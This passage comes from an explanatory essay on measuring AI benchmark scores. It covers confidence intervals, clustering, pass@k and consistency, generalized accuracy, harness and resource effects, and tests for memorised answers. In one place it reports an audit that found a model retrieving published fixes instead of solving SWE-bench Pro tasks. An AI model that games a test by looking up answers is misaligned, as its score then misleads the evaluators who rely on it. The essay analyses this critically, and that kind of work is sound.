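which makes the lead 3 ± 2.3 points. Luck is no longer a good explanation. As a check, imagine tossing a fair coin for each of the 35 disagreements. The coin would split them 25 to 10 or more unevenly less than 2% of the time.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the models agree. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 151 of the 500 items, and the paired calculation would give the original 4.8 points. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both, and calls the gain in precision "free". Readers usually can't get this gain themselves, because two published totals don't show where the models disagreed. Miller therefore asks authors to publish the paired difference with its standard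 error, and the correlation between the models' scores.

Miller illustrates the point with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming problems and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. Although Dreadnought leads on two of the three tests, the data support only Galleon's lead. The paired confidence interval for its lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

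### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that each item is an independent draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, asks several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. The usual advice for language-model evaluations, which comes from Miller's 2024 paper, is to calculate clustered standard errors. Miller took the technique from the social sciences, where researchers often survey several people in the same school or village.

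The formula adds a term for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster. Let $d_i$ be the score on item $i$ minus the average score. Summing over these pairs gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\, d_j$$

If a model tends to get the items in a cluster right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items always go together, each cluster counts as a single item. If they are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same.

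Using real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP's 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and they were about as informative as 1,000 independent questions would have been. On MGSM, which presents each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test with several questions for each passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Because the effect varies so much between tests, an evaluator has to calculate it for each one.

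Repeated runs on one item also form a cluster. The invented email test had four runs on each of 50 threads, and 168 of the 200 runs succeeded. Treating all 200 as independent gives a success rate of 84% ± 5 points. But the model was right every time on 35 threads and wrong every time on 4, so most of the repeats added little information. Calculating from the 50 thread averages gives 84% ± 8 points. One run on each thread would have given ± 10, so quadrupling the runs narrowed the interval by about a fifth. One run on each of 200 different threads would have halved it to ± 5.

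Miller calculates how much the variance of a score falls when each item is run more than once. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, two runs per item reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

This matters when planning a test. In another of his examples, a benchmark of 198 questions, each run once, can reliably detect a difference between two models only if it is at least 13.2 points. With ten runs per question, that minimum falls to 7.5 points. He suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions so that they can detect a difference of 3 points, under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable.

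An evaluator might instead try to make the runs agree by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items of a true/false test. At zero temperature, the model would always get the items where that chance was above one half right and the others wrong. This would remove the randomness within items but triple the variance between them. The total variance would be the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, and repeating the runs could no longer reduce it.

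### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average can hide how successes are distributed across items. Let $p_i$ be the model's success rate on item $i$. If it makes $k$ independent runs at each item, then across the $N$ items in the benchmark

$$\text{at least one success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{all successes} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k$$

Evaluators write these as pass@k and pass^k, which are easy to confuse. The table compares two models that both average 80%.

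| | Every item has $p = 0.8$ | 80% of items always solved, 20% never |
|---|---|---|
| Average over runs | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| All five runs | 33% | 80% |

For unattended work, a user would rather have the second model and keep it away from the tasks it can't do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues similarly that failures allow targeted remedies when they occur on a fixed set of tasks, but not when they vary from run to run. Telling the two patterns apart requires running the benchmark more than once.

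Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, tests data analysis on 80 tasks with real spreadsheets and documents. Its main score is the share of tasks that a model solves on all five attempts. It reasons that people still have to check answers that are right only some of the time, and the model was supposed to save them that work. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 both averaged 64% per attempt, but Gemini solved 41% of tasks on all five attempts and Opus solved 54%. A model with a 64% chance on every task would have solved only about 11% on all five, so both models, especially Opus, were much more consistent than their averages alone would suggest.

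OpenAI used this measure to promote GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* shows the same figure, the highest of any model. But it doesn't list Astra among the top three for average success per attempt, where Inkling 2 Small leads with 71.3% and the third-place model has 70.5%. Inkling 2 Mini answered the most questions correctly at least once in five attempts, with 91.3%.

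Astra solved 50 of the 80 tasks on every attempt, which contributes 62.5 percentage points to its average. Since that average can't exceed 70.5%, the other 30 tasks contribute at most 8 points, so Astra succeeded on at most about 21% of its attempts at them. This makes it fairly close to the model that either always or never solves a given task.

With only 80 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for Astra's 62.5% runs from 52% to 72%. Astra solved seven more tasks than Claude Opus 5, which solved 43 (54%) in August. Whether that lead could be luck depends on how many tasks only one of the two models solved. If Astra alone solved eight and Opus alone solved one, a split that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time between equally capable models. If the counts were 15 and 8, the lead would still be seven but could easily be luck. The published totals don't show how the tasks were split. Selection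 also tends to inflate the top score on a long leaderboard, as it does when only the best of many attempts is reported.

Five successes in five runs aren't enough to show that a task is safe to delegate. A model with an 80% chance of solving a task will succeed in all five runs about a third of the time, and even a model with a 55% chance will do so about one time in twenty. A company that wants near-certainty about a particular task has to run it many more times.

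Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether models had become steadier as they became more capable. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that had survived a check for errors. With $\hat p_t$ for the success rate on task $t$ and $T$ for the number of tasks, their measure of consistency is equivalent to

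$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_t \hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$$

A task that a model always or never solves scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. In the table above, the model with an 80% chance of solving each item would score 0.36 and the other would score 1. With only five runs, chance makes models look steadier than they are, and the first model would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The measure also gives a high score to a model that reliably fails, so readers need to see the success rate as well.

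Consistency remained low across all the models, and they solved clearly more tasks at least once than they solved every time. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with other measures, such as how well models coped with reworded instructions and how accurately they judged their own chances of success. On this overall score, models released over 24 months improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task.

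The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that any remaining variation would come from other causes, such as rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. They acknowledge that this may make the models look steadier than they would be in ordinary use. The results are good evidence that average scores can rise without equal gains in reliability. They are weaker evidence about the latest models, since the newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.5. Astra's steadiness on spreadsheets may be due to progress since then, or to a test on which steady results are easier to achieve.

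### These items, or items like them

Before calculating an interval, an evaluator has to decide what the score is supposed to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) starts from this decision and distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to them.

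In the email test, the estimate is 84% both for the 50 chosen threads and for further threads of the same kind. For the chosen threads alone, the uncertainty comes only from variation between runs, and the interval is about ± 3 points. For further threads, the choice of threads adds uncertainty, and the interval is the ± 8 points already calculated. The ± 5 from pooling all 200 runs is too wide for the chosen threads and too narrow for further ones.

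Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable measure for a company that wants a model to fill in its 50 standard forms. But most readers of evaluation reports care about questions that aren't in the test, so they need generalized accuracy. The choice of measure can change how two models compare. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the evidence would support the claim that one model did better on those questions, but not that it is better at questions of that kind.

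AISI's network test is an extreme case because its sample contains only one network, The Last Ones. Ten runs give an estimate of a model's success rate on that network, but not of how much the rate would vary across similar networks. More runs on the same network wouldn't help estimate that variation, so AISI would need to test more networks. AISI likewise doesn't use its two simulated networks to estimate time horizons, because two are too few.

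To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues used generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. (These are statistical models, separate from the AI models under test.) In a simple version, the probability $p_{mi}$ that AI model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the question's difficulty $b_i$:

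$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - b_i$$

If a model has an 80% chance of answering an average question correctly, it has about a 60% chance on a question one unit harder and a 92% chance on one a unit easier. The statistician treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population, usually a bell-shaped one, and estimates its spread from all the models' answers together. The fitted equation then predicts accuracy on new questions from the same population.

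Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the intervals may be too narrow, although NIST notes that the method also provides some ways to check the assumptions.

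The analysis also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard: Penguins in a Table, which contains word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin problems, models tended to give consistent results on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, success varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. Repeating runs is therefore more useful on the logic problems, and adding new questions is more useful on the penguin problems.

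On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. What is hard for humans may differ from what is hard for language models, or the labels may be inaccurate even for humans. Either way, adding questions labeled "easy" may not make the test easier for the models.

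Miller's formulas and NIST's generalized accuracy both treat the items as a random sample from a larger population. In practice, experts usually wrote questions, discarded some and published the rest, so the larger population consists of whatever else they might have produced in the same way. A hospital that wants to know how well a model will answer questions about its own patients can't rely on an interval from GPQA-Diamond, however narrow, because the interval applies only to questions produced the way GPQA-Diamond's were.

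## How harness, prompt and budget change a score

A confidence interval reflects only the random variation in a test whose settings stay the same. Two evaluators can give the same model the same items and still get scores that differ by far more than chance would explain, because one of them gave the model a better memory, a longer time limit or permission to search the web.

The prompt is the simplest example. If the grader in the email test accepts only "14:00" and the prompt doesn't specify a format, a model that answers "two in the afternoon" will fail. *Frontier Lag* cites a study of mathematical reasoning by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in which the ranking of leading models could change with the prompt format, the sampling settings, the random seed and the hardware.

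### Tools, effort and attempts

The same model can score much higher in one product than in another. The 101 tasks in MBABench 2.0 require models to build financial models in spreadsheets. On the results page that accompanies Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, OpenAI's Astra passes 15.8% of them in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also passes 7.9%, so whether Astra appears to lead it depends on which Astra score is used. Astra's two scores represent only 16 and 8 tasks, so luck may explain part of the difference.

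The choice of harness doesn't always change a score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, the model MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of tasks whether it ran in Codex or in Anthropic's Claude Code. Because the effect varies, no standard adjustment can correct a score for its harness.

Tools can also change what a score measures. On SWE-bench Pro, models must fix faults in real programs, and the correct fix may already be on the internet or in the program's recorded history. When Cursor, a company that sells a programming tool, sealed that history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor's audit had found that in 63% of its successful runs, Opus retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Those runs account for about 55 of the original 87 points,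 but the score fell by only 14, so Opus could apparently work out most of the fixes it had been looking up. The higher score is reasonable for a programmer who only wants the fault repaired, but it overstates how well the model would handle a fault that nobody has fixed before.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Higher effort usually uses more tokens, the fragments of text that developers pay for. The benefit varies a lot between tests. On OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long tasks in ordinary computer programs, Claude Opus 5 scored 36.9% at high effort and 44.3% at maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra gained less on Agents' Last Exam, scoring 55.9% at low effort, 57.6% at medium, 57.2% at high and 60.0% at maximum, according to LLM Reference's record of OpenAI's launch chart.

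Differences of a few points between settings are hard to tell from luck if the evaluator ran each setting only once. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, another test of fixing faults, with three models and two harnesses. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. Terra's small dip between medium and high effort could easily be due to luck.

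Someone can also easily inflate a score by trying ten settings and reporting the best result, which reflects both a better setting and a luckier run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this practice "benchmaxxing".

### Machine resources

When a model writes and runs programs, its score is affected by how much memory and processing power it has available. Anthropic discovered this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that the benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the leaderboard's system tolerated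 brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource limits, from strictly enforced to none. The success rate rose by 6 points across that range. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the interrupted attempts would probably have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut these failures by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra resources let the model use methods that hadn't worked under the tighter limits.

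For example, one task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing standard data-science packages, which can use up a small machine's memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A tight memory limit favours the second approach, although an ordinary user with a large computer might not care which one a model uses.

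The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic says time limits can matter too. It says its pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its service was slower when busy, but it hasn't measured that effect. It advises doubting any lead of less than 3 points on such tests until the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. This uncertainty adds to the sampling error.

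Technical issues can also remove items from a test. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested the models o3 and o4-mini. Leaving out 23 problems could have changed the score by at most 4.6 points, which is larger than the gap between many models on a leaderboard.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The largest well-documented effect concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which humans can solve. Players act, watch what happens, and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed.

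OpenAI was puzzled when its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, scored only 7.8% on these apparently simpler games. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness. Sol reasons privately before each action, but the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

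OpenAI built a version that kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which means summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on this measure, so Sol went from about a quarter of the human average to about four-fifths. The published scores don't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of compaction.

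In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to the nearest $100, Standard | Cost to the nearest $100, Provider Adapter |
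|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter, where there was little room for improvement. An evaluator who used only one harness would have misjudged how much effort matters on the other.

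The bottom row is odd in two ways. First, if the "none" setting really leaves no hidden reasoning to preserve, the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Second, on the Standard harness, the "none" setting scored much higher than low effort. Perhaps Astra wrote more of its thinking into the notes when it couldn't reason privately, and so kept more of it. ARC Prize offers no explanation.

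The Provider Adapter, the harness with better memory, also cost less to run. A budget of $20,000 would have covered a run at any one of the four highest effort levels on the Provider Adapter, but no run on the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That is the best of six results on the more favourable harness. Many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. Astra's best result on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement on Sol's. About 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% are the gap between the two models on the Standard harness, and the other 37 are the gap between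 Astra's best results on the two harnesses.

### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies. Every model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the games, and must select what to remember on its own. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions.

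OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex retain it. A test that discards this reasoning therefore measures a situation that users of those products never encounter. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the harness greatly affects the result.

I think both are right about different questions, and the disagreement is mostly about which question ought to get the headline.

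Someone choosing a model for a product should look at results under the settings the product will use. The common harness is more useful for comparing how well different companies' models learn unfamiliar games, though it isn't perfectly neutral. When a harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more points than one that learned to keep good notes.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human players remember why they made their last move. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also tried a more elaborate harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and patrols. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG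 results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

Developers sometimes test a model with settings that customers can't use. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI published a score of 5.5% for Sol on the security test ExploitBench, then changed it to 11.5%. The higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that isn't available in the commercial version of Sol. It may still be a good estimate of what the model can do.

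ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses and labels each one. This is more useful than reporting only one score, because readers can also see the gap between them. A large gap suggests that a customer who builds a product on the model should take particular care over how the product handles memory.

### Scores as lower bounds

Let $S_A(c)$ be model A's success rate under settings $c$, and let $M_A$ be its highest success rate under any settings that the evaluator would accept as fair. Whatever settings the evaluator tries,

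$$S_A(c) \le M_A$$

Apart from sampling error and faulty grading, a score is a lower bound on what the model can do with good elicitation. The elicitation must also be fair, because a model that looks up the answers may score higher without showing more of the ability being tested.

Suppose the evaluator tests model A under settings $c$ and model B under settings $d$, and A scores higher. These scores are only lower bounds on $M_A$ and $M_B$, so $M_B$ may still exceed $M_A$. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort on the Standard harness, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have ranked it below Opus. At maximum effort on the same harness, Astra scored twice as high as Opus. Opus's 30.2% was also well below what it could achieve with help, since it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built later.

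Evaluators often raise the effort or the budget until the score stops improving. This is sensible, but a plateau shows only that raising the same setting further won't help much. On the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 54.8% to 59.3% to 62.7% over the three highest effort levels. Changing what the model could remember raised the score to 98.6%, well above the limit of about 65% or 70% that someone might have guessed from those figures.

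This is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. A high score under any realistic settings is enough to cause concern, but a low score is reassuring only if the evaluator tried seriously to elicit the ability. A criminal may spend much longer on the harness than the evaluator did.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The benchmark has 122 public tasks from 55 areas of work, such as laying out a circuit board or extracting figures from a company's annual report. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks at its "xhigh" effort setting. Fable's score, at its maximum setting, covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model ran in place of Fable.

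The missing tasks look suspicious, but they can't account for the lead. Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra a score of 73.1%, and OpenAI says that the new Astra scored 5.2 points more. If both used the same scale, the new Astra scored about 78.3% and Fable about 72.8%. Suppose that Fable would have earned a fraction $x$ of the available credit on the nine excluded tasks. Its score on all 122 would then be

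$$\frac{113 \times 0.728 + 9x}{122}$$

Full credit on all nine tasks would raise Fable's score to 74.8% and leave Astra 3.5 points ahead. No credit would lower Fable's score to 67.4% and widen the lead to 10.9 points. OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by publishing Astra's score on the 113 tasks that Fable completed. Luck could also have affected the reported 5.5-point lead, which corresponds to the credit for only about seven tasks.

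The effort settings affect the score and cost halves of OpenAI's claim differently. Fable ran at its highest setting and Astra apparently did not, so the settings probably didn't hold down Fable's score, but they may well have raised its cost. Terra gained only about 4 points between low and maximum effort on an earlier version of this benchmark. If Fable behaves similarly, a lower setting might have cost much less and scored nearly as well. A fair cost comparison would show both models at several settings, so readers could compare the lowest cost at which each reaches a given score.

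The result also depends on the choice of measure. OpenAI's 5.5 points refer to a score that gives partial credit for unfinished work. The leaderboard also lists a pass rate, which counts only tasks that a model fully completed, and the two measures can rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra has a higher partial-credit score than Claude Opus 5.5, 73.1% against 71.6%, but a slightly lower pass rate, 42.6% against 43.4%. The pass rate matters more to a customer who can't finish the work personally.

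Fable does better on other tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the models' scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. With each model at its highest effort, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62. This is compatible with OpenAI's result because the tasks are different, but it makes Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam poor evidence that Astra is the better model in general.

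### Academic papers that test older models

Companies have a strong incentive to get good results from their own models. Academic researchers often have less money and publish more slowly, so their papers can understate what current models can do. In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September), David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor tried to measure how far these papers lag behind current models.

A search of OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, found 112,303 records for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the model's more subjective judgements.

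Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they calculated how far the best model in the paper scored below the best model publicly available when the tests were run. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In papers from the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

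The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size. Most papers don't give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median gap of 10.45 points. Assuming a full year lowered the median to 3.83, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median was 3.52. Researchers who reported dates may have been unusually careful in other ways too, so 3.52 may be too low for the literature as a whole. The 10.45 estimate may be too high, partly because Gringras and Salahshoor treated most papers that name the model only as "ChatGPT" as tests of the old GPT-3.5.

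Researchers may have used poor settings as well as an old model. Among 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode whose full text was available, only 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. It may have been on in the others too, but their readers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or the settings.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such choices, even if each is a modest handicap, could add up to a large drop in a SWE-bench Verified score. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as an older model, no tools and a simpler harness, to reach 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. The other six are estimates, so 9.9% is not a measured score.

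They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear evidence of this. They didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change.

A study's age matters more when the model failed than when it succeeded. If GPT-4o summarised medical records accurately in a well-run test, that remains good evidence that language models can do such work. If it failed without reasoning or tools, the result is still useful to a hospital that uses GPT-4o that way, but it's weak evidence about a model released two years later. Someone who wants to know whether the newer model can do the task should rerun the test with it, using better settings.

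## Changing the questions to detect memorised answers and shortcuts

A score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, even when the test used the right settings. In the invented email test, a program that copies the last date in each thread would score 84%, the same as the model. A model that had memorised some of the threads during training could also score well. An evaluator can distinguish between these explanations by editing the threads so that each explanation predicts a different result.

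| Explanation of the passes | After adding a last line that mentions some other date | After changing the agreed date throughout the thread |
|---|---|---|
| The model works out what people agreed | Still passes | Still passes |
| It copies the last date | Fails | Still passes |
| It remembers the thread and its answer | Still passes | Fails |

The evaluator needs both edits, because each leaves one of the lesser explanations possible. They also have to run the original and edited threads with the same harness, because a change of settings could otherwise cause the difference in results.

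### Clever Hans and the climbing puppets

Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, tapping out its answers with a hoof. People suspected the trainer of signalling, but Hans still answered correctly when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Neither should have mattered if the horse could count, but Hans failed without both. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping in response to slight, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

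Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a talk she gave at a large AI conference in 2025. She wants AI researchers to borrow the experimental controls that psychologists use with animals and babies. Her six principles ask them to:

- watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines
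- test rival explanations with control experiments
- vary the items
- look for the mechanism behind an answer
- separate what a system knows from what the task lets it show
- study failures and publish negative results.

Mitchell thinks the control experiments may matter most and that AI evaluators mostly skip them. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

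Controls can go wrong too, as one of her examples from research on babies shows. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the babies showed no preference. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, 17 years after the original study, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

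### New numbers, extra clauses and irrelevant kiwis

The best-known tests of this kind for language models start from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. It filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-problem test, and tried 25 models on them.

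Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, as one would expect if they had seen some of the originals in training. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. However, the 21 results aren't independent of each other, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would have benefited.

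The shift in the average score is better evidence than the spread of scores between versions, because luck alone can produce a wide spread. Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the spread as a sign of fragile reasoning. The best and worst of the 50 scores differed by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. But a solver with an 80% chance of getting each problem right has a standard error of 4 points on a 100-problem test, and the best and worst of 50 such tests would typically differ by about 18 points.

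They then made the problems longer. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. A harder version lowers the rate again, to $0.30 after 25 minutes ($24), and a still harder one also takes 25% off any bill above $10 ($18). Scores fell by more with each added clause. Some fall is expected, since any solver who occasionally slips will slip more often on a longer problem. A constant risk of error at each step wouldn't explain the acceleration, because it would make each successive fall slightly smaller. But an extra clause can add more than one step, as the discount does, so the acceleration isn't clear evidence of pattern-matching either.

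Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems lowered the scores of every model tested, by more than 65% for the worst affected. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail generally didn't help.

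This is good evidence that those models often turned a phrase into an operation without determining whether the phrase affected the answer. The evidence would be stronger with a human baseline, because a child who has learned that every number in a school problem is needed might also subtract the small kiwis.

### Fresh problems of the same difficulty

Templates can only produce variations on existing problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned entirely new ones. Human writers produced 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. The final set, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 problems that remained after the answers were checked and problems were selected to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers.

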